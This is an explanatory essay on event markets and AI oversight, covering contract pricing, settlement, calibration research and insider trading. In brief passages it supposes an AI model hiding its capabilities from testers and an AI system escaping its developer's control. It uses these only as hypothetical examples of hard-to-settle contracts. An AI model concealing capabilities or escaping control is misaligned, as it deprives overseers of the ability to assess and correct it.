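# What happens to oversight when every future event carries a tradable price

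## What is an event market, and what would it mean to price every future event?

An event market, or prediction market, is a venue where people buy and sell event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Traders and readers therefore take a contract's price as the probability of the event. In 1503, gamblers bet on who would be the next pope, and the University of Iowa opened one of the first electronic markets for the 1988 US presidential election. Event markets stayed small for a long time, and academics were among their keenest supporters. In the mid-2020s, two companies, Kalshi and Polymarket, began to draw billions of dollars a month. Some people in the industry now talk about putting a price on nearly everything.

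If every future event had a price, some of those events would concern artificial intelligence, such as a serious accident, a model failing a safety test or a regulator stepping in. The people who oversee AI, by noticing risks, judging how serious they are and acting on them, could read those prices like anyone else. The prices might alert them sooner, but might also mislead them, since a trader with enough money can move a price and a contract on an accident pays somebody if it happens.

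### One trade, step by step

Suppose a venue lists the question "Will a leading AI developer report a serious safety incident to a government before July 1?" A YES contract costs 30 cents, and a trader buys 100 of them for $30. If a developer reports an incident in time, each contract pays a dollar, so the trader collects $100 and gains $70. If no developer does, the contracts pay nothing and the trader loses the $30.

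Somebody has to take the other side, in this case a trader who buys 100 NO contracts at 70 cents each, for $70. The venue holds the combined $100 and pays it all to whichever trader is right. The winner's profit is the loser's stake, minus the venue's fees.

Simple arithmetic shows why the price can be read as a probability. If the true chance of the event is *p*, a YES contract is worth *p* dollars on average, so a buyer at 30 cents gains an average of *p* minus 0.30 dollars, which is a profit only if *p* is above 30%. Someone who puts the chance at 45% expects to gain 15 cents a contract and should buy YES. Someone who puts it at 20% should buy NO at 70 cents, which they expect to pay off 80% of the time, for an average gain of 10 cents. Purchases of YES push the price up and purchases of NO push it down, so it settles about where the money on the two sides balances. Pew Research Center's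 *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that a YES contract at 40 cents is meant to represent a 40% chance.

An event contract's price may differ from the event's probability. The price is an average of traders' opinions, weighted by how much they bet, and a cautious trader may stay out of a good bet. In *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, the law professors Macey and Enriques (2026) point out that the economist Charles Manski proved that a price equals a probability only under assumptions that may not hold. They also describe the most common known error, the favorite–longshot bias, in which low-priced contracts win less often than their prices imply. An AI catastrophe in any given year would presumably trade as a longshot, so its price could overstate the risk, though how well such prices forecast is a large,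 separate question.

### Who is on the other side

Most venues match traders through an order book, a list of the prices at which people are willing to buy or sell and the number of contracts they will trade at each price. Suppose sellers of the incident contract offer 200 at 30 cents, 500 at 31 cents and 1,000 at 33 cents, while the highest bid from a buyer is 28 cents. Readers usually take the midpoint, here 29 cents, as the market's probability. A new trader then buys 1,000 contracts at once, taking all those offered at 30 and 31 cents and 300 of those at 33, for a total cost of $314. The lowest remaining offer is now 33 cents, so the midpoint has risen although nothing has happened to make the incident more likely.

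Liquidity is how much people can trade without moving the price far. The same $314 would not have moved the price at all in an order book a hundred times deeper. A thinly traded contract still shows a price to the nearest cent, and readers can't tell from that price whether it comes from thousands of people trading or from one person with a few hundred dollars.

Much of the liquidity comes from market makers, traders who post offers to buy and to sell at the same time and profit from the gap between the two prices. In *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026), the Dartmouth economist Eric Zitzewitz sorts the institutions now active on these platforms into three groups. Some are market makers, who mostly try to keep their books balanced. Others quote prices on parlays, which are bundles of bets that pay only if every bet wins. The rest trade against the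 habits of small bettors, such as overpaying for longshots.

Professional market makers have little reason to bother with an obscure question. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, designed a substitute, the logarithmic market scoring rule. A program sells both sides of the contract to all comers and sets the price by formula:

price of YES = e^(y/b) ÷ (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here *y* and *n* are the numbers of YES and NO contracts it has sold so far, and *b* is a figure that the market's sponsor picks. The sponsor can lose at most *b* times the natural logarithm of 2 on a yes-or-no question. With *b* at $100, the sponsor risks about $69, and a trader can move the price from 50 to 70 cents by spending about $51. With *b* at $10,000, the sponsor risks about $6,900 and the same move costs about $5,100. Polymarket used this kind of program until late 2022, when it switched to an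 order book. A sponsor can therefore produce a price on any question cheaply, but making that price hard to move costs more, and for an unpopular question someone has to be willing to pay for it.

### Who decides whether it happened

Settlement is the decision on whether the event happened, after which the contract pays. The settlement source is the record, instrument, report or person used to decide this. Kalshi files rules for each contract with its US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), naming the source and the condition for payment. Kalshi's staff then settle the contract by what that source reports. Polymarket's international venue accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it within a set window. If someone does, holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on the answer.

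Traders therefore bet on a contract's wording and on the source used to settle it, both of which can differ from the event as ordinary people understand it. In February 2026, Kalshi opened a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of office by the end of that month. American and Israeli strikes killed him on February 28. The rules made an exception for death, so Kalshi paid out at the last price before he died, and holders of YES did not get the full dollar.

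Kalshi's weekly markets on which company has the best AI are a milder case. They settle based on Arena, a ranking determined by votes. According to a review of the industry's data in the magazine Asterisk (2026), AI experts do not regard Arena as a credible measure. Traders in these markets profit by predicting the Arena ranking, regardless of how good the models are.

### How large the markets are

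Pew Research Center put the combined monthly volume of Kalshi and Polymarket at less than $5 billion in September 2025 and about $24 billion in April 2026. Legal sportsbooks in the United States took around $14 billion a month in bets in 2025. The latest monthly figure for prediction markets is $123.6 billion, for October 2026, according to Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026), which summarizes a report by a16z crypto, part of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. That total covers the whole industry, but Kalshi and Polymarket account for about 95% of it according to DefiLlama's *Are Prediction Markets Still Hot?* (2026), so the wider coverage explains little of the increase.

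The way analysts count explains a good deal more. These totals are "notional", meaning that they value every contract at the dollar it might pay, whatever the buyer paid for it. The 100 YES contracts in the example above count as $100 of volume, though the buyer paid $30. The gap is much larger for a parlay that costs a fraction of a cent. *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) examines a record day in September when long-shot parlays made up 38% of Kalshi's volume. Bettors had staked $4.1 million on them, or about a third of a cent per dollar of reported volume. For October, Basis Desk gives $22.7 billion in cash paid for contracts, which is less than a fifth of the headline number but more than the cash paid in all of 2025.

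Very little of this money concerns risks to the public. Chernikova reports that sports and combination bets made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before November 20, 2026, and that finance and economics together made up less than 1%. Trading on politics comes in bursts. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) counts $2.7 billion traded on the 2026 midterm elections on the two venues and $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections. Asterisk's review of AI markets up to March 2026 found dozens of questions with about $25 million traded on them, mostly on which company would have the top model on a given date. That is roughly a hundredth of the amount traded on the midterms.

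### What "everything" would mean

Tarek Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, told a conference of the trading firm Citadel Securities that the long-term vision was to "financialize everything and create a tradable asset out of any difference in opinion," Kotaku reported. Under that vision, Kalshi could sell a contract wherever two people disagree.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, proposes what he calls "info finance." Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) reproduces his definition: you "start from a fact that you want to know" and then "deliberately design a market to optimally elicit that information" from the people who trade in it. Prediction markets are one kind of info finance. The difference between Buterin's program and Mansour's has practical consequences for oversight. A company that follows Mansour's lists whatever people enjoy arguing about, and sport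 dominates. Under Buterin's, somebody first has to decide that the answer is worth having and then pay for a market good enough to find it. That might be a regulator who wants to know how likely a certain kind of AI accident is.

Kalshi has been moving toward contracts on small, everyday events. *Kalshi Quietly Enters The Consumer 'Insurance' Business With Kalshi Cover* (Gouker, 2026) describes an insurance-like product, with contracts on the weather and on concerts, that the company launched without an announcement. The number of listings has also grown quickly, from roughly 220 contracts on US-registered markets in all of 2021 to more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone, according to CFTC figures cited by Macey and Enriques. How far this can go depends partly on the rules about which contracts an exchange may list. The CFTC amended those rules on December 4, 2026 (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves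 Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026).

Nobody can price every event, because a contract needs clear wording, traders, and a source to settle it. Traders may soon be the easiest of these to find, since software can trade in markets too small to be worth a person's time. Asterisk's reviewer runs a forecasting company that put language models into a play-money market in January 2024. The models were primitive by today's standards, but they beat most of the human traders there.

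The settlement source is the harder limit, and it affects the questions that matter most for AI. Public records can settle whether the European Union fines a developer before 2028, but no record shows whether a model is hiding its capabilities from testers until somebody finds out. A market on the second question would need a stand-in, such as whether a named evaluator will publish a finding of concealment by a certain date. A market in everything would therefore price AI risk largely through the reports of the people who oversee AI, and traders would gain or lose money on what those people write.

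### Who oversees AI now

Oversight has three steps, and different people take them.

The companies that build AI models do most of the checking for problems, testing the models before release and watching for misuse afterward. Outside testers also examine some models, usually with the developer's permission. They include METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and the British government's AI Security Institute. Journalists, independent security researchers, whistleblowers and ordinary users catch some of the problems that the companies and testers miss or don't disclose.

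The company's own safety staff are the first to judge how serious a problem is, and they mostly apply thresholds that the company wrote. Government technical bodies and academics form their own views when they can get the evidence. Courts do too, usually years later.

Action has to come from people or institutions that can stop or change something. Company executives can delay, restrict or withdraw a model. The AI Security Institute can test a model but cannot order a developer to do anything. In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The United States has no single AI regulator, so the work falls to legislators, existing agencies and state attorneys general.

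The developer is involved in every step, and it usually has the most to lose from bad news. A price would come from outside that chain. If a contract jumped from 5 to 20 cents overnight, a reporter would have a reason to investigate. Officials arguing over whether a danger is remote would have a number that neither the company nor its critics had set. A rule could also tie action directly to a price. Hanson's "futarchy" proposal goes furthest, with citizens voting on goals and markets picking the policies to achieve them.

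### The hope and the fear

The hopeful case for event markets is that they pay people for what they know. Macey and Enriques call a continuously updated estimate of an event's probability the main social product of these markets, and argue that trading on superior information usually improves it. On this view, an AI engineer who has seen a worrying test result could earn money by buying YES on an incident, and the resulting price change would warn the public without any executive's approval. If a company claimed that its systems were safe, traders who disbelieved it could profit by betting against the claim. In 2007, before the present boom, a group that included the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman wrote that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making," according to Asterisk.

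The worry about event markets starts from the same payment. A contract that pays when something bad happens rewards the person who makes it happen, and a contract that settles on a report rewards whoever can bend the report. Macey and Enriques want lawfully informed traders left alone, but they take this danger seriously enough to want some contracts off the exchanges. They compare these contracts to life insurance on a stranger. A widow who collects on a policy has suffered a real loss, but a speculator who insures a stranger's life only gains from the death, and the law has long refused to recognize the speculator's contract. With AI, the saboteur might be an employee who lets a dangerous test run on, and the report might come from an evaluator whose findings are now valuable to traders. If a company also spends a little to hold down the quoted risk of its own product, and the public watches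 only the dangers that are actively traded, overseers could end up seeing less than they do today.

Macey and Enriques would have exchanges refuse to list contracts on narrow outcomes that traders can influence. That rule is easier to apply to hurricanes than to incidents at an AI laboratory, where the few people who know most about the next incident are often also best placed to cause it or to write the account of it.

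## Would market prices warn of AI risks in time?

Event markets have a good record on the subjects people trade most, such as elections, interest rates and sport. For a price to be useful as a warning to AI overseers, it must rise while there is still time to act and seldom rise when nothing is coming. Researchers have begun to measure whether prices do this for wars and ceasefires, but have hardly studied AI. How well prices would warn of an AI accident therefore depends heavily on how closely it resembles the events traders already price.

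### How accurate the prices have been

The largest check so far concerns calibration, the match between prices and frequencies. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, took 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025, and compared the prices with what happened. Le sorted the trades by subject and by the time left before the contract closed, and for each group fitted a line:

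log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

The odds of a probability *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). If *a* is near zero, raising the quoted odds to the power *b* gives the true odds. When *b* is 1, prices are well calibrated. When *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, so favorites are underpriced and longshots are overpriced. When *b* is below 1, prices are too extreme.

Political contracts on Kalshi had a slope of 1.83 between two days and a week before closing, so estimating the true odds means raising the odds implied by the price to the power of 1.83. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, which become about 4.7 after this adjustment, a probability of 82 or 83%. Weather contracts in their last hour had a slope of 0.69, so the same price corresponded to a probability of about 64%.

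The table gives some of Le's slopes for Kalshi. The last column takes a price of 10 cents and applies the slope for contracts more than a month from closing, leaving out *a*.

| Subject | Last hour | Two days to a week | More than a month | What 10 cents means, more than a month out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 2% |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.74 | 2% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 5% |
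| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.36 | 5% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 7% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 11% |

For most subjects, the favorite–longshot bias is large long before a contract resolves, which is when a contract on an AI accident would usually trade. The size of the bias depends on the subject, and Le has no category for AI. Contracts on technology launches fall into a large group labeled "Other", which Le left out of the comparison between the two venues. Le also dropped prices below 5 cents, where many contracts on disasters would trade, and estimates that about half of the variation in the slopes is noise. The last column is therefore a rough guide to how wrong a 10-cent price can be, but it is too imprecise to correct one.

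Calibration alone doesn't make a price useful. A forecaster who gave every contract on Kalshi a 38% chance would be well calibrated, since about 38% of them pay out, but the forecasts wouldn't show which contracts were more likely to pay out. So researchers also compare prices with rival forecasts. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) compared them over the last month of the 2024 US elections, using trading data that Kalshi supplied. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. On the presidential race, the four market forecasts without tight betting limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185. Three well-known models built on opinion polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252, close to the 0.25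 that someone would score by always answering 50%.

That result is weak evidence because the presidential race is one event. The markets gave Trump 57 to 60% on average and the models gave him 50 or 51%. If Harris had won, a market at 58 cents would have had a Brier score of about 0.34, and the models would have done better. Kalshi also beat the models in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven, so they add little independent evidence. The nineteen Senate races were more independent, and in those Kalshi and FiveThirtyEight's model were almost level, at 0.090 and 0.094.

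Kalshi did worse than FiveThirtyEight on 24 races for the House of Representatives, by 0.241 to 0.192 on a score where lower is better. Those contracts opened six days before the election and drew $236,000 in total. Crane and Strumpf say the sample is too small to tell whether thin trading or a bad week explains the result. They see the same pattern in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Sethi, Seager and colleagues, in which some statistical models beat a prediction market in the less visible races of 2024.

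Economic statistics are the best case for event markets because they have a known release date, an official number and plenty of public data to work from. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compared Kalshi's contracts with the forecasts economists normally use. Kalshi's median forecast for headline inflation missed by 0.063 percentage points on average, against 0.081 for Bloomberg's survey of economists. The two were about equally accurate on unemployment and on inflation excluding food and energy. On the eve of every Federal Reserve meeting since 2022, the interest-rate outcome that Kalshi's traders thought most likely was the one that happened. Kalshi beat interest-rate futures only because of the September 2024 meeting, when its traders leaned toward the half-point cut that followed.

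### Why other researchers get worse results

Clinton and Huang (2025) judge the 2024 markets less favorably in *Prediction Markets?*. They examined more than 2,500 political contracts over the last five weeks of the campaign. The share that predicted the outcome better than chance was 93% on PredictIt, a small exchange with academic roots that caps each trader's stake, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. But in Crane and Strumpf's comparison of markets on the presidential race, PredictIt scored worst and Polymarket scored best.

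The two results are compatible. Crane and Strumpf scored the same races on every venue, while Clinton and Huang scored whatever each venue had listed. Polymarket lists many niche contracts, such as a candidate's exact winning margin or whether a speech will include a particular word. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), these contracts were the least accurate, and once Clinton and Huang allowed for the type of contract, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly. PredictIt still did better than both. The studies also measured accuracy differently. A test of whether a price points the right way treats 51 cents and 99 cents alike, while the Brier score gives the more confident price a better score if it is right and a worse one if it is wrong.

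Aktuğ and Torul (2026) used a third measure, which venue's price reflects news first, and attributed nearly 85% of this price discovery during the 2024 race to Polymarket and the British exchange Betfair. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) concludes from Clinton and Huang's figures that the most visible market was also the least accurate. This seems too strong, given how much of the gap between Polymarket and Kalshi is explained by their mix of contracts.

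Clinton and Huang did find a problem that doesn't depend on which contracts are chosen. A Harris contract and a Trump contract should together cost about a dollar, but on 62 of the last 65 days before the election they didn't, and the mismatches grew more common toward the end. If traders leave errors in one of the most heavily traded political questions in history, they will leave larger ones in a question about an AI laboratory that few people follow. Pricing every event would also mean listing mostly niche contracts, which have the poorest record.

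### Accurate and late

In March 2025, Polymarket reported that its prices were right 90.4% of the time a month before settlement, counting a price as right if it was on the correct side of 50 cents. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) points out that this proves little, because about 74% of Polymarket's yes-or-no markets settle as NO, so a price that stays low is usually right. If yearly contracts on an AI catastrophe stayed below 50 cents, they would pass this test every year until the catastrophe happened.

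Fan and colleagues instead looked at events that did happen and counted how many had contracts that reached 50 cents beforehand. They compared 208 unscheduled events from Polymarket's geopolitical markets, including military strikes, ceasefires, talks and sanctions, with 51 interest-rate decisions by central banks. They dated each geopolitical event by its first public report. One day before the news, the main contract stood at 50 cents or more for 56% of the geopolitical events and all 51 rate decisions. A week before, the figures were 43% and 98%. Another 22% of the geopolitical contracts crossed 50 cents in the last day, many in the last few hours.

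One day before the event, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, but only 32 cents for strikes and ceasefires. AI oversight deals with both types of event. A vote on a bill or the release of a model resembles a summit, because many people prepare for it and word gets out. An AI system escaping its developer's control is more like a strike, and may be even harder to foresee, because somebody plans a strike and could trade on the plan.

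Many of the low prices were mistakes about timing. Polymarket often lists the same question with a series of deadlines, which Fan and colleagues call a ladder. On February 21, 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, the contract for a strike by February 28 traded at 20 cents, March 31 at 63 cents and December 31 at 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely, but not that week. They had made the opposite error in January, when the contract for a strike by January 31 reached 78 cents and then paid nothing. Across 282 ladders, only about one eighth of the information in the prices was about when an event would happen.

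How well the warnings perform depends on how a reader interprets the prices. A reader who treated a single contract at 50 cents or more as a warning of an event within seven days would have caught 43.5% of the events, and 24% of the warnings would have been right. A reader who calculated the seven-day chance from the whole ladder of contracts would have caught only 19% of the events, but 44.5% of the warnings would have been right.

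Fifty cents is a high threshold for AI, though. A regulator would want to hear about a dangerous system long before the odds were even, and wouldn't need much certainty to make a phone call or send an inspector. When Fan and colleagues lowered the threshold until the ladder caught half of the events, about one alarm in four was followed by the event within the week. That is a reasonable basis for asking a laboratory questions, though not for shutting it down.

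### Monitoring and detection

The CIA, other American agencies and British government analysts have all tried internal prediction markets. Asterisk's reviewer, who built Google's current internal market, says the trials were small and had mixed success. Fan and colleagues report that an article in the US Army's *Military Intelligence Professional Bulletin* has since proposed using Polymarket's odds as leading indicators of security threats. At least one case supports this proposal. In June 2025, many Middle East experts dismissed the possibility that Trump would strike Iran's nuclear program, but markets gave a 58% chance of strikes that week, and the bombers were already on their way.

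Asterisk counts 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks, with $3.8 billion traded on them, and rates risk tracking as the most useful application of event markets. It adds that the prices help readers follow a known crisis but rarely reveal a new one, because a story must already be large before enough people trade on it to make the price informative.

Few people wanted to bet on Kalshi's early COVID-19 contracts, even though the risk was serious. From July 2021 the exchange ran weekly questions on case numbers and vaccinations, much as experts had recommended, and they averaged $8,000 in trading. One was on whether Germany would pass 35,000 cases in the week ending December 28, 2021. It traded at 3 cents a week before the Omicron variant hit and settled as YES. No hospital system or health agency seems to have used the prices.

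For AI, this suggests that prices would be most useful after the first public sign of trouble. If a developer admitted that a model had behaved dangerously in testing, traders would quickly put odds on a recall, a fine or a second incident. Before any public sign, prices could reflect the danger only if people who already knew about it traded, and it is uncertain whether AI insiders would. Markets would also miss a risk that nobody has spotted, since someone has to think of the question before a contract can be written.

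### Five-year risks and the cost of waiting

Many of the AI risks that worry overseers most could take years to appear. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI system causes some named disaster within five years. The true chance is 1%, but YES trades at 5 cents. A trader who knows this should buy NO for 95 cents, since it pays $1 99 times in 100 and so is worth 99 cents on average. The average profit is 4 cents on 95, or 4.2%, which is about 0.8% a year over five years, before fees.

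Suppose YES on a five-year contract trades at 5 cents when the true risk is about 1%. An informed trader could buy NO for 95 cents and collect at most $1, but the same 95 cents in a safe bond paying 4% a year would grow to about $1.16. The trader buys the bond, and the price stays at 5 cents. NO would have to fall to about 81 cents to match the bond, so YES could trade as high as 19 cents, nearly twenty times the true risk, before anyone had a financial reason to sell it down. The people holding the price up might overestimate the danger, enjoy long odds or want the number to look alarming. If a one-month contract were mispriced at 5 cents in the same way, buying NO would return 4.2% in a month, about 64% a year, and somebody would correct the price within days.

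For a warning system, a price that fails to respond is worse than an inflated one. If YES costs 5 cents, a buyer who could earn 4% elsewhere needs the true chance to exceed about 6% before the purchase makes sense. The risk could therefore grow from 1% to 6% over a year of bad test results while the contract stayed at 5 cents, and an overseer watching for a jump in the price would not see one.

Le's figures fit this account. Averaged over subjects and trade sizes, the slope is 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closes and 1.32 more than a month out, so longshots are most overpriced when the contract is far from closing. Other causes could produce the same pattern, such as traders simply liking longshots. A venue that paid interest on the money it holds would remove most of the problem.

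### Bets that pay out after a disaster

Extreme risks push the price the other way. A contract on a catastrophe pays its holders when money may be of little use to them. Suppose a trader puts the chance of the disaster at 10% but expects a dollar afterward to be worth a fifth of a dollar now, because shops are shut, banks are failing or the venue itself may not pay. Let *q* be the price of YES. One time in ten the trader gains 1 − *q*, worth only a fifth as much, and nine times in ten loses *q*. The bet breaks even when

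0.1 × 0.2 × (1 − *q*) = 0.9 × *q*

which gives a *q* of about 0.022. A 10% risk trades at roughly 2 cents. With *p* for the chance and *m* for the value of money afterward, the general formula is

*q* = *pm* ÷ (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

If *m* is zero, as it would be for human extinction, the price is zero whatever the danger.

Readers can't correct for this discount because they don't know *m*. A price of 2.2 cents fits a 10% risk if traders value money after the event at a fifth of its usual worth, and an 18% risk if they value it at a tenth. For milder bad news, the price errs in the other direction. Money is scarce in a recession, so a trader may value a dollar more than usual. If *m* is 2, a 10% risk trades at 18 cents. Diercks and colleagues found some evidence of this in Kalshi's contracts, which slightly overstated the odds of higher inflation and unemployment. For the same reason, traders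 might overprice an AI incident that knocked a few percent off share prices, though they would underprice one that brought down the power grid.

Changes in the price are more reliable than its level. Under this formula the quoted odds are *m* times the true odds, so if *m* stays constant, the quoted odds double when the true odds of disaster double. An overseer could learn from a rise from 2 cents to 4 without believing either number. But the cost of waiting also affects the contract and can stop its price from moving at all. With both effects, a five-year disaster contract at 5 cents might reflect a 1% risk, if nobody bothers to correct the price, or a 21% risk, if buyers discount it because they doubt they would enjoy the winnings.

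### Thin trading and loose wording

Researchers disagree on how much the size of a market matters. Clinton and Huang found that more heavily traded contracts were no more accurate than others of the same type. Fan and colleagues saw no sign that volume brought earlier warnings. In Le's data, large political trades on Kalshi were made at worse-calibrated prices than small ones, but that finding didn't replicate on Polymarket. Asterisk's review of markets from 2024 to March 2026 found that higher volume went with better accuracy, but only for contracts that lasted 90 days or more. Contracts on AI risk would mostly be long, so thin trading is more likely to hurt their accuracy than that of the average contract.

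Even markets on famous AI companies can be thinly traded. On Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, traders had bet $319,365 across all the possible answers. The page showed a 7% chance of a valuation between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion. Buying YES cost 11.1 cents and buying NO cost 96.8 cents, so someone selling YES would have got about 3.2 cents. Any probability between 3 and 11% was consistent with those offers. That range hardly matters for a valuation, but people might ignore a 3% chance of an accident and hold an emergency meeting over an 11% chance.

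Vague wording is a separate weakness, and it has already affected AI contracts. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) tests AI systems as traders and leaves out one Kalshi contract on the month's top AI model. Under the published rule, the contract would pay if a given Claude model was "the top-ranked AI model" at a set time on April 30, but the rule didn't name the ranking. Rankings can disagree, so the outcome would have depended on which one the exchange chose. A guide from DeFi Rate, a site that covers these markets, is more specific. It tells traders to use Arena's text leaderboard with one setting switched off, and warns that a bet on a model can lose even if that model leads another Arena category.

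Contracts on "loss of control" or a "serious incident" will be harder to settle than contracts on the "top model". A contract writer can avoid the vagueness by choosing something checkable, such as a fine above a stated amount, but a fine may come years after the harm. Contracts that can be settled more exactly tend to give later warnings through their prices.

### What AI contracts have shown so far

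Most of the record concerns which company is ahead. On March 24, 2026, PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026) listed a 97% chance that Claude was the best AI that day, by the markets' definition. For the end of the year, it listed Claude at 48% and OpenAI at 14%. It also listed a 4% chance that Claude 5 would be released by March 31, with $997,000 traded, and a 22% chance that it would be released by April 30, with $258,000 traded. Subtracting the first price from the second, as Fan and colleagues recommend, gives about an 18% chance of a release in April. Prices like these reflect what traders expected, but it takes many settled contracts to show whether 22% was a good estimate.

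None of the accuracy studies described above scores AI contracts as a group. For AI laws, the closest evidence comes from contracts on other policies, which Asterisk's review judged accurate where trading was heavy. The review also found that a few famous questions, such as a ban on TikTok, attracted most of the money. An AI bill with national attention would probably get a reasonably accurate price, but an amendment to reporting rules for developers might get no trades at all. There is almost nothing to score on AI incidents. The reviewer doubted that companies or policymakers could learn much from the AI markets that do exist.

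### Forecasters with no money at stake

Overseers can also ask forecasters for a probability directly. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect predictions without bets, and overseers can consult "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. These forecasters don't have to lock up money for five years, and their answers don't depend on what a dollar will buy after a disaster, so this approach largely avoids the two pricing errors above. Asterisk's reviewer, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, learned of COVID-19 from the site in February 2020, in time to cancel a trip. The reviewer also writes that Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with little effect on institutions.

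The best human forecasters have been too slow to anticipate AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to estimate long-term dangers to humanity, including AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. A market made up of the same people would have set a similarly low price on that outcome.

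AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, but the objection is fair, and the institute had listed the same caveat and planned a new human round. Live contests also point to a near tie. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, humans took the first two places and an AI system built by the company Preseen came third, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* in Astral Codex Ten.

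AI forecasters still rely on markets. ForecastBench takes half of its questions from forecasting sites and shows contestants the current price or crowd estimate. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what a contestant would score by copying that number. Of 527 contestants, 442 did significantly worse than copying would have, and after a correction for multiple tests, none did significantly better. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the number and 68.1 with it, while copying would have scored 70.9 and always answering 50% scores 50. Only some of those numbers come from real-money markets, since Metaculus has no bets and Manifold uses play money. The test still shows that a crowd's estimate is hard to beat and that basic AI forecasters do much worse without one, and many AI risks have no such estimate.

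AI forecasters make the biggest difference by lowering the cost of a forecast. Alexander asked one, made by the company FutureSearch, whether a charity could halve the rate of common colds by 2040. It took five minutes and $8 to return 7%, citing 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. An overseer could afford to ask such a system hundreds of questions about AI risk every week, including questions too vague for a contract. It is less clear how far to trust the answers on unusual, long-range events. Alexander also asked for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch put it at 1% and Preseen at 2.2%. Alexander, whose own movement is working for such a treaty, didn't accept the figures, arguing that the systems haven't proved themselves on questions like this.

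The same software could improve the markets. Preseen's founder told Alexander that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months and had taken most of the easy profits there, while rivals with similar systems were entering the market. This competition should correct small pricing errors in contracts too obscure for human traders, which would ease the problem of thin trading. It does much less for the five-year contract at 5 cents, because the software's owner, like a human trader, can buy the bond instead.

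## Would markets bring out what AI insiders know?

Forecasters outside an AI company, whether people or software, work mostly from what the company and its testers have published. The company may not have disclosed the facts that would change their estimates most, such as a test result that alarmed the safety team or an intrusion that engineers are still cleaning up. Supporters of event markets hope that people who know such facts will trade on them.

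This is informed trading, which means trading on knowledge the public lacks. It can work as a disclosure channel because insiders can't profit without buying, and buying moves the price. Suppose a charity sponsors a market on a serious AI incident, using Hanson's automatic market maker with *b* set at $10,000. The market opens at 50 cents, and outsiders who see no cause for alarm sell it down to 10. An engineer then learns something that makes the incident certain and buys until the price reaches 99 cents. The contracts cost about $45,000 and pay about $67,900. If the event happens, the profit on a purchase like this is

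profit = *b* × ln(final price ÷ starting price)

which here comes to about $22,900. The outsiders who sold too low supply about $16,100 of that and the charity supplies the rest, in effect as a reward for the leak. With *b* at $100 the engineer would make $229, which few people would risk a job for.

### The case for letting insiders trade

The forum post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* applies this argument to AI companies. It suggests that markets could keep policymakers and the public informed about what happens inside the labs, partly by drawing out private information, and that someone might subsidize the most important markets. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, made the same case for his own business when he told Axios that the platform "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market," according to Gizmodo's *The Great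 Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

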